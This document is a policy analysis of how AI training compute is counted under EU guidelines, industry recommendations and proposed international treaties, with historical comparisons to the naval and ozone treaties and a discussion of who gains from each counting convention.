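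Counting low-precision operations at a discount would favour firms with chips that support low precision and engineers who can keep such training stable. Under equal counting, these firms still save chip time, but they reach a compute threshold on a smaller budget. The rules can therefore apply to them sooner than to a competitor with the same budget that trains in 16-bit arithmetic. Equal counting does not appear to give anyone an unfair advantage, because precision makes little difference to what a model can do at a given number of operations.

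Counting only active parameters makes a much larger difference. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, putting all 1.6 trillion parameters into the simple formula would give about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 9.7 × 10^24. That would move the model from just under the EU's threshold to about three times the US states' threshold. A dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B has the same total either way.

DeepSeek and other developers of mixture-of-experts models therefore gain from this convention, though it is hardly a special favour, since the chips never perform the operations it excludes. But sparse designs can reduce the compute needed to train a model without reducing its capabilities, so even a correct count may leave a sparse model below a threshold that an equally capable dense model exceeds. This mainly helps firms with enough memory to hold all the inactive parameters.

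The European Commission's April 2025 consultation draft used active parameters in the simple formula. The final version uses total parameters but limits the formula to some dense models, for which the active and total counts are the same, so the change does not affect which firms benefit.

### Variants and components

Developers often make many versions of a model from one pre-trained base. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that they report only the best version above a threshold about every six months, arguing that assessing every version would be extremely expensive and provide little extra information.

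This rule would help large developers with many products. A company that released twelve variants a year would report two, while a company with one model would save nothing. The cost argument is reasonable for variants that differ only in tone or speed. It is weaker for a variant trained in biology, which might score below a general-purpose one on most tests but be more useful to someone making a weapon. The Forum would let developers report such a variant voluntarily but would not require it.

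The European Commission did not adopt this rule, though its broad definition of a model also reduces the number of notifications. The provider must still assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, so these duties would cover the biology version.

Under the April draft, a provider's own modification could create a new model if it used more than a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a provider had used another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to make a programming version of a model with systemic risk, the European Commission would have presumed that this was a distinct model needing its own risk assessment. Under the final guidelines, the programming version is part of the original model, which saves paperwork for providers that do a lot of post-training.

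The Forum also recommends that if a developer combines models and then trains them together, all their compute should count toward one total. If the developer has never trained them together, each model should count separately, even if customers use them as one product. The Forum's example is a chat model with a separate safety filter.

Counting each model's training compute separately would favour firms whose products use several models. Suppose a product sends each question to one of three models, each trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training them took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but none reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25. A competitor that used 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP to train a single model would exceed the threshold with less than half the compute.

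Casper and colleagues would instead count everything that goes into the final system, which may contain several models. Erben and colleagues agree with the Forum on models that stay separate, arguing that a group of models typically has no abilities that its members lack. They may be right about a product that picks the best model for each question, but this is less clear when models check and build on each other's work.

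The Commission has no explicit rule for such products, and its rule for combined weights would not apply because the weights stay separate. In practice, its approach probably matches the Forum's. The two may differ when a developer merges weights without further training, which the Forum's recommendation does not clearly cover.

### A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26

None of the invented model's totals reaches 10^26 FLOP, so the choice of convention would not affect its status under the US state laws. Under these laws, the same disputes would arise for developers whose final runs use between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

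Firms with models between the two figures gain most from a higher threshold. A company with models above 10^26 has the same duties either way, and may be worse off with the higher threshold because more of its competitors avoid those duties. The largest developers would do best with a threshold above all their own models, but if that is impossible, they may prefer one low enough to cover their rivals too. The pressure from France and Germany to raise the EU threshold fits this pattern, since both governments wanted to help smaller domestic companies.

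The size of the total matters even above the threshold. If a provider argues that its model should not count as one of the most advanced, the European Commission considers how far the total exceeds 10^25. A total of 1.06 × 10^25 would support the provider's case better than one of 5.36 × 10^25. The provider must still supply the evidence and comply with the extra duties while the Commission decides.

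### From the Commission's draft to its final guidelines

In April 2025 the European Commission asked companies and others to contribute their practical experience (*Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The consultation closed on 22 May, and the final guidelines followed on 18 July. The table lists the main changes to the counting rules and who gains or loses from them.

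| Subject | April draft | Final guidelines | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for a general-purpose model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | Helps developers of small models |
| Modifying another firm's model | Fixed thresholds | A third of the original model's compute | Helps firms that modify models |
| Accuracy | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | 30% overall error | Helps all developers, especially near a threshold |
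| Recomputation | No rule | Excluded | Helps developers that are short of memory |
| Training parent and reward models | No explicit rule | Excluded | Helps developers that train their own |
| Public synthetic data | No exemption | Excluded | Helps open developers and users of public data |
| Discarded synthetic samples | Estimates allowed if the number is unknown | Counted in full | Raises totals for developers that discard many samples |
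| Estimate before training | Pre-training only | Cumulative total | Requires earlier notice from developers with large post-training |

The Commission says in a footnote to the final guidelines that it raised the lower cut-off because non-commercial groups had trained several of the draft's example models purely for research, and the examples therefore did not represent the models the law should cover.

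The two lists of examples are consistent with this explanation. The draft listed four models, ranging from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission dropped the two smallest and added six, all above 10^23 FLOP. Some of the new examples were trained on 36 trillion tokens, while the highest count in the draft was 3.3 trillion. Typical compute for models of about one billion parameters was therefore higher than the draft suggested. Frontier developers had little to gain from this change for their main products, which used at least a hundred times as much compute, but it may have helped with some of their smallest models.

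The European Commission first proposed fixed limits for modifying another firm's model, of about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3.3 × 10^24 for models with systemic risk. The final version instead sets the limit at a third of the original model's compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, mistakenly describes the draft limit this way. For a firm modifying Llama 3.1 405B, the limit rose nearly fourfold, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP.

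The Commission also dropped a draft rule on modifying models just below 10^25. A firm that modified such a model could have taken on the duties for systemic risk if the combined compute exceeded the threshold, but only if the firm knew the original total or could reasonably have been expected to know it. The Commission had reasoned that without this rule nobody would have assessed the modified model, because the original developer had no duty to do so.

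That rule would have covered a firm that added 10^24 FLOP to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The final guidelines explain why the Commission preferred a relative limit for modifications, but not why it removed the combined-total rule. Removing that rule helps firms that build on other companies' models more than it helps frontier developers.

The final guidelines tightened the requirement to estimate compute in advance. The draft required a developer to estimate only its pre-training compute before the large training run began. The invented model's pre-training takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer would not have had to notify the Commission then. The final guidelines require an estimate of the cumulative total, so if the developer already plans to use 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The change disadvantages companies that do much of their training after pre-training,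 including many frontier developers.

### What respondents asked for

The software trade association BSA (2025) urged the Commission to replace rigid compute thresholds with a more flexible, risk-based approach. It also wanted clear and proportionate rules for companies that build on other firms' models. In a statement about its submission, BSA warned that a rigid threshold could misidentify which companies the law covers.

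AFME represents banks and other financial firms, which mainly use AI models in their business. It objected to using compute as the only test for a general-purpose model, but considered the draft's cut-off of 10^22 sufficient for the time being. It wanted the Commission to refine the measure as the technology developed.

FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, doubted that the calculation was practical, because the necessary figures were not always available and many kinds of work might have to be included. It also argued that a capable model, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, could fall below the cut-off. The institute assumed that o4-mini had about 8 billion parameters and calculated that it would need at least 400 billion training tokens to count as general-purpose.

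The practical objection is stronger than the example given for it. The model's size is unconfirmed. If it has 8 billion parameters, the usual formula gives 10^22 FLOP at about 210 billion tokens, half the institute's figure. Developers commonly train even much smaller models on trillions of tokens, so a model of that size would probably also exceed the final cut-off of 10^23 FLOP.

The final guidelines met some of these requests. The Commission kept compute as its main test for whether a model is general-purpose but, as Orrick notes, now calls it an "indicative criterion" rather than a legal presumption. In exceptional cases, a model can be classified differently from what the cut-off implies. The looser rules for modifying models suit the companies BSA represents. But the Commission raised a cut-off that AFME had been willing to accept.

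The fact that a change matches a request is weak evidence that the request influenced it. The Commission acknowledges the consultation as a whole, along with advice from the JRC's experts and others, but does not attribute any change to a particular respondent. It also presented an earlier version to the member states on 30 June. These three responses are even weaker evidence of what frontier developers wanted, because none of the organisations trains frontier models. We can't make a similar comparison for the US Commerce Department's 2024 rulemaking because the department never issued a final rule.

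### How much of the Forum's advice became official

The Frontier Model Forum's brief made seven recommendations:

| Forum recommendation | April draft | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Count all precisions equally | Yes | Yes |
| Allow either a design-based or a hardware-based estimate | Yes | Yes |
| Leave out recomputation | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Leave out discarded versions | Partly, depending on timing | Partly, if only humans learn from them |
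| Treat models that were never trained together as separate | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Accept approximations of less than 5% | Yes | Replaced by the 30% tolerance |
| Report only the best variant in a fixed period | No | No |

The Commission's hardware method also differs from the Forum's because it takes utilisation into account.

The 5% rule is the clearest sign that the Forum's brief influenced the draft. Both use the same figure for the same purpose in similar words, so the Commission's drafters had probably read the brief or something based on it. That is unsurprising, since Casper and colleagues knew of only two open sets of counting guidelines in 2025, the Forum's and the Commission's own draft. The final guidelines replaced the 5% rule with a more generous tolerance than the Forum had requested.

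Erben and colleagues reached many of the same conclusions as the Forum, including those on precision and discarded experiments, for technical reasons that do not depend on which company benefits. This is a good reply to the suspicion that industry wrote the rules.

However, their agreement is not independent confirmation, because Erben and colleagues explicitly built on the Forum's brief, which they describe as a consensus among several leading AI developers. They also relied partly on informal conversations with company employees, and they treat industry support as one of the brief's advantages. If the Forum left out something important, they could have left it out too.

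However, they wanted developers to report estimates by both methods, while the Forum would accept either, and they explicitly set aside the Forum's proposal for fixed reporting periods. They also had contact with the Forum's critics, since Casper and colleagues thank both Erben and Heim for discussions and feedback.

The Commission rejected some of the experts' advice that would have helped developers. The experts recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and leaving out reusable synthetic data. The Commission kept the threshold and counted private synthetic data, which puts the invented model above the threshold instead of below it. It also rejected the experts' stricter proposal to require two estimates. These decisions do not suggest that the Commission consistently favoured large developers.

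The Commission's two texts and the three consultation responses contain no evidence that the Commission designed a counting rule to help a particular company. The same is true of the conventions on precision, active parameters and recomputation, which technical reasons are enough to explain.

The exemption for parent models is more open to question. It helps the largest developers, and the Commission stated it explicitly only after the consultation. But there is also a technical reason for it, because nobody has a reliable way to divide a parent's training compute among the models that learn from it. Evidence of favouritism would have to come from the Commission's own reasons for granting the exemption, since a developer's request would show only that the company wanted it.

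## How a treaty could define and update a compute threshold

Researchers and campaign groups have written the detailed proposals for limiting training compute by treaty, while the government initiatives of 2026 are much more general. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) by Miotti and Wasil, would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Such proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

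### Limits in the published drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers fear that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, has published the full text of an example treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code, give officials supervised access to its data, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only training techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

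At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, 10^24 FLOP cost about $700,000. Pre-training the Allen Institute's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula, so Scher and colleagues' proposed ban would have covered a model built by a non-profit. They chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will make models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable.

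The draft has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, aimed mainly at models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it could stop them from making large changes to them. The limit would allow fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on about 41 billion tokens.

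MIRI's draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, self-play and large-scale searches for good training settings. It therefore covers some discarded versions that the European Commission would leave out. The definition does not mention synthetic data or parent models, although the approved list would cover methods of generating data. The draft counts operations either as performed or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation would therefore count as one, while a 32-bit operation would presumably count as two.

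Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes much higher limits in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025). He would limit training to 10^27 FLOP and running a model to 10^20 operations per second. In his example, the US government first asks companies to stop training above the cap and requires them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. It then negotiates an agreement, under a new international agency, with China and other countries that can make advanced chips.

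Aguirre starts from a model's output and counts back through every computation that could have changed it, including data preparation and the training of any larger model that supplied data. The count stops where a person has significantly changed the input, and it excludes versions discarded on the basis of human judgement.

This definition counts compute that passes from one model to the next. Suppose a company trains three models in turn, using 4 × 10^26 FLOP for each, and trains the second and third on text written by the model before. The third model's total is 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is over the cap, although each run was well under it. But a model trained on web pages also learns from text written by other companies' models, and no developer could trace the compute behind all of it.

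| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^27 FLOP |
| Lower tier | Approval and inspection above 10^22 | Registration above 10^25 |
| Synthetic data and parent models | Not mentioned in the definition | Counted |
| Discarded versions | Counted in large searches for settings | Excluded if a person rejected them |
| Power to change the limit | Technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | International agency, after discussion with member states |

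The invented model from the comparison of firms would exceed the limit in MIRI's draft through its pre-training alone, which used 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under Aguirre's draft, its total would be 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, mostly from the parent model, but the developer would only have to register it.

### What governments have proposed

The main government text of 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), does not mention compute. It was launched with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, on 21 September and has 22 signatories, including the President of the European Commission. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear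 sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the call does not specify the technical thresholds and that the United States, China, Britain and France have not signed it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU still supports the initiative despite American resistance, and that the EU says talks are under way in forums such as the G7. The United States and China agreed in September to a channel for AI incidents and to further talks, but have announced no limit on training compute.

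The kind of institution the call describes could still use training compute to decide which models to test, and it would then need a convention for how to count that compute.

### Treaty text or annex

Scher and colleagues put their numbers in the main text to make the example concrete, but expect a real agreement to leave much of the detail to annexes. They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settles the details of inspections with the IAEA.

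Changing a treaty's main text usually requires each country to ratify the change, which can take years. Governments can change an annex faster, but a country may then have to follow a rule that its legislature never approved.

Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers without ratifying the change. They try to agree unanimously, and if they can't, they need a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most of the other members. The decision binds every member. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

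A compute treaty could define training compute in its main text, for example as all operations that contribute to a model's capabilities, and put the formulas and exclusions in an annex. But a technical change to the annex can have the same effect as raising the limit. Excluding private synthetic data, for instance, would reduce the invented model's total from 1.06 × 10^25 to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The treaty could therefore require a larger majority for changes that lower totals than for changes that raise them.

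### A closed list or inclusion by default

A closed list names the kinds of work that count toward the threshold. Developers can see what the law covers, but a new technique doesn't count until governments add it, and developers have a reason to shift work to kinds the list omits. Under inclusion by default, all work counts unless a rule excludes it. The total may then include work that adds little to the model, and developers will argue for exclusions.

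Erben and colleagues propose a rule that includes work by default. They consider it impractical to write a rule for every technique, since a new one can appear and spread within a year. They also advise against excluding safety training, because it can make a model more capable and is hard to separate from other training. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would let its technical body allow exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above its ban threshold.

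Counting every technique unless it is explicitly excluded suits a ban better than counting only those on a closed list, because a technique missing from the list could allow the kind of model the treaty is meant to prevent. Developers would need to declare each exclusion they claimed and the number of operations involved. Otherwise inspectors would see only the final total and could not tell how much a developer had left out.

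### Hardware totals or itemised counts

The simplest count for inspectors would be all the computation a cluster did while a developer was working on a model, because they would not need to see the code or the training data. But the total would include failed runs and experiments. If the invented developer did all its own work on one cluster, the hardware total would be 2.36 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the Commission's figure. A developer doing a lot of research would have to train smaller models to stay within the same limit.

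An itemised count avoids this but relies on the developer's own description of each job. A treaty could combine the two by starting from the hardware total and letting the developer subtract whatever it could document. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the records.

To prove that a job was an experiment, a developer may have to show inspectors valuable research. If it refused, the job would be counted. Erben and colleagues add that developers might have to run excluded work on separate machines so that it could be distinguished through hardware measurements, and that this separation could slow communication between parts of a training run.

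### A margin below the limit

A ban needs a rule for totals close to the limit. Under the Commission's 30% tolerance, inspectors could rule out a breach of a 10^25 FLOP limit only if the reported total was below about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If they relied on power readings and allowed for the worst error in the V100 experiment, 41%, they could accept readings only up to 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

A margin that wide would deny honest developers 41% of the compute the treaty was supposed to allow them, and everyone would plan around the reduced limit.

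A treaty could instead limit the result of a prescribed formula, such as six times the active parameters times the training tokens. Two governments with the same figures would then get the same total, and errors in the formula would not affect whether a run was legal. But developers would design models to lower the formula's result. Erben and colleagues note that some image models use the same parameters many times on a single picture. A language model could similarly pass each token through the same layers repeatedly, and the formula would count those parameters only once per token. Using the formula or the hardware estimate, whichever was higher, would reduce the incentive to do this, but it would bring back some of the measurement error.

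Governments could also agree in advance to tolerate small breaches. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not be violations. Unlike an exploded bomb, a model that exceeds a compute limit remains usable, so a similar rule for AI should require the developer to delete the model or return to a checkpoint from before the breach.

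### Adding up related runs

MIRI's draft applies its limits to each training run and has no explicit rule for adding runs together. A developer could do ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on one model and claim that none exceeded 10^23, although they totaled 9 × 10^23. Another government could reply that the ten runs were one process, and the text would not clearly settle the dispute.

Counting all the compute used to produce the starting weights would prevent this splitting. But it would also forbid any further training of a model that was over the limit before the treaty began, even to correct a dangerous fault. A separate allowance for later training, such as MIRI's 10^23 FLOP, would permit some further training and still prevent splitting if it covered all later runs together.

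For open-weight models, the treaty would also have to determine who can use the allowance. The first few firms could use up a single worldwide allowance, but if each firm had its own, ten firms could train the same model in turn and add 10^23 FLOP each. It would be more sensible to count the further training along each model's line of descent. Developers would report how much further training each published version had already received, and the next developer would add to that figure. This method would depend on honest records from developers in many countries, and a firm that started from an undocumented model would need a default figure.

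### Fixed, scheduled and frontier-linked limits

A fixed limit becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, four years after the treaty was signed, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to reach a capability that had required about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at signing. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, though they admit that such a restriction is controversial and would normally be a bad idea.

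A treaty could instead schedule the cuts, for example by reducing the limit to a third of its previous value every year. Developers could plan ahead, and nobody could gain by lobbying between conferences. But the schedule would depend on a guess about how fast methods will improve. If they improved only twofold a year, after three years the limit would be more than three times stricter than intended. If they improved fivefold a year, it would be more than four times looser than intended. Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate, cited in the same paper, is that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

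A reporting threshold could instead move with the largest known training run, for example by staying at a tenth of its compute, but the same formula would not work for a ban. If every developer obeyed a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the largest new run would be at most 10^25, so the next limit would be at most 10^24, and the one after that at most 10^23. If the formula used the largest run in history, the limit would never change.

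A company could also raise a reporting threshold tied to the frontier to 10^26 FLOP by announcing a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would free its own smaller models from the rules. It could instead keep quiet about the run and leave the threshold low enough to cover its rivals.

Erben and colleagues warn that other ways of updating invite similar behaviour. If reviews happen on fixed dates, developers can schedule their training around them and choose what to reveal beforehand. If a permanent body assesses the threshold continuously, a company can disclose a capability when it suits the company, without releasing the model. They suggest publishing a projected range well in advance, with an emergency procedure for breakthroughs and perhaps a minimum time between ordinary changes. They also raise the idea of giving the authority its own budget for experiments on training efficiency. The authority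 would then depend less on developers' claims, though testing methods at full scale would be extremely expensive.

Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. Either government could therefore restore the old limit even as training methods improved. To avoid this, a treaty could let an emergency cut stand unless both governments rejected it, though both might find that harder to accept.

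Governments can also lower the threshold only so far in practice. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that as the threshold falls, finding hidden computing sites becomes unworkable before other kinds of enforcement do. Satellites can reliably spot facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^25 in a month, but would take eight years to reach 10^27. Governments enforcing a ban at 10^24 or 10^25 therefore have to rely on chip records and informants to find sites that satellites might miss.

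### When to raise or end the limit

A treaty meant to buy time for safety research also needs a way to relax its limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most instead covered how a single country could leave.

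Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. The paper warns that companies would work hard to formally meet any condition for resuming, whether or not the danger had passed. However, if developers knew when the limit would end, they could spend the period preparing to scale up as soon as it did.

Countries could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the treaty began building one, the members should have time to respond before it was ready.

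### Standard displacement and the ozone panels

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy faced a similar counting problem in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. They agreed to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons, but a ship's weight depends on what it is carrying. The treaty therefore defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship fully crewed, armed and supplied, but "without fuel or reserve feed water on board", and defined a ton as 2,240 pounds.

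Excluding fuel was a convention, since no warship goes to sea without it. It gave the five governments a quantity they could all calculate, but it did not affect them equally. Navies that had to cross oceans, such as Britain's and America's, could carry extra fuel without using up their allowance. Excluding experiments from training compute would similarly help the companies that do the most research.

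Ships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to eight inches did not count toward a navy's battleship quota, and the major navies soon treated these limits as targets, building cruisers at or near both. Developers would probably plan training runs the same way, so treaty drafters should expect many models just below the threshold.

An exact definition did not prevent cheating either. The treaty had no inspectors, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers well over 10,000 tons while declaring that they complied. The definition helped only when outsiders could examine a ship, as in 1936, when the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar and the British had a chance to confirm that it was overweight.

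The Washington treaty called for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall more than 6,000-fold in that time.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol review its rules at least every four years, with advice from expert panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel and its committees include many specialists from companies that make or use the controlled chemicals, because these specialists know which substitutes work. Members serve as individuals, must disclose their interests, and may have to stay out of discussions where they have a conflict. They report on what is technically and economically possible, and governments set the limits.

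Companies' interests also helped the Protocol, because DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, expected to sell the replacements. Frontier AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell if governments ban large training runs, so a panel drawn mainly from their staff would be less likely to support strict limits.

Scientists could also check the Protocol's results independently of the companies. In 2018, atmospheric researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again, and later studies attributed much of the increase to eastern China. Training leaves no such trace in the air, so a compute treaty's members would depend much more on records and inspections.

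### Using developers' knowledge

A compute treaty would still need advice from developers' staff, since few other people know how companies generate rollouts or how many they discard. These advisers should have to disclose their current employer and any shares or options they hold. They should also have to disclose whether their employer has or plans a model close to a threshold under discussion, because a small change in the count could then be worth a great deal to the company.

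Appointing experts from rival firms would help where the firms' interests differ. A company that trains dense models has no reason to favour a generous rule for sparse ones, and a firm without a large parent model gains nothing directly from leaving parent models' compute out of the count. But most large developers benefit from leaving out experiments, so their experts would not expose a bad argument for doing so. The panel would also need members from universities, cloud companies and non-profit developers such as the Allen Institute.

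The panel could publish a set of real and invented models as test cases and calculate their compute totals under every draft rule, so that governments could see the effects of each proposal before voting on it. Llama 3.1 405B would test how the rules treat long texts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro how they treat sparse designs, and an invented family of models how they treat distillation and merging. Anyone could then see which kinds of company would gain from a change in wording.

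Olmo 3 would be particularly useful because its developer published so much. The design formula gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model. The hardware method, applied to its 977,000 chip-hours with an assumed utilisation of 40%, gives about 1.39 × 10^24. If the limit fell between these figures, the run would be legal under the design formula but illegal under the hardware method. The drafters could discover this before adopting the rule, while no government yet had a stake in a real case.

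Independent teams should then recalculate the totals without help from the developers that proposed the rule. Universities could do this for published models. For secret models, government laboratories in at least two rival countries could work from the same confidential records and compare results. If the teams disagreed because the rule's wording was unclear, the panel could rewrite it. If they disagreed about the facts, they would need more evidence from the developer. This would be slow, and companies would worry about leaks to foreign competitors, but a mistake in a ban could do far more harm.

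These safeguards would do little if developers' experts also chose the policy. The experts should advise on what a technique does, how much compute it uses and whether records can show it, while governments would decide whether that compute counts toward the threshold.

### Capability tests

The Finnish-Norwegian call refers to capability thresholds, and Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit models' capabilities if anyone could confidently predict them before training. A test can show that a finished model is dangerous, but by then the developer could use it secretly, or someone could steal it.

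Rival governments may also find a test result harder to check than a compute total. Developers can tune their models to published questions, but if the questions are secret, other countries have to trust whoever ran the test. Testing also needs skilled staff, and the European Commission's AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to Uuk's summary of a New York Times report.

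These problems weigh less when a treaty regulates release and leaves training alone, with a compute threshold as the initial filter for testing.

### Company size and research spending

California's SB 53 already combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. A treaty could go further and regulate any organisation above a certain revenue or research budget, however much compute each of its models used. A research-spending test would cover experiments, parent models and failed runs without anyone having to divide them among models.

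The main objection to a spending threshold is that a budget does not show what a particular model can do, and the organisations that most worry a rival government may not publish accounts. A military laboratory has no revenue, and a state can hide its research spending in a larger budget. Companies could also divide their work among subsidiaries and contractors, and the same sum buys different amounts of compute in different countries. High spending could still be a useful reason to register and inspect a private company, but a treaty between rivals could not rely on it alone.

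### Limits on hardware

Controlling the chips avoids some disputes about what counts toward a model's training compute. MIRI's draft would forbid clusters more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At peak 16-bit speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10^24. Keep the Future Human proposes a looser rule, under which networked clusters faster than 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working.

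The main objection to regulating hardware is that the same chips run existing models for hospitals, businesses and other ordinary users. A cap on total hardware would restrict that use along with training. Monitoring every large cluster would require inspectors or control devices in data centres around the world. Inspectors would also have to tell permitted training runs from prohibited ones, and under MIRI's draft they would still do so by counting operations.
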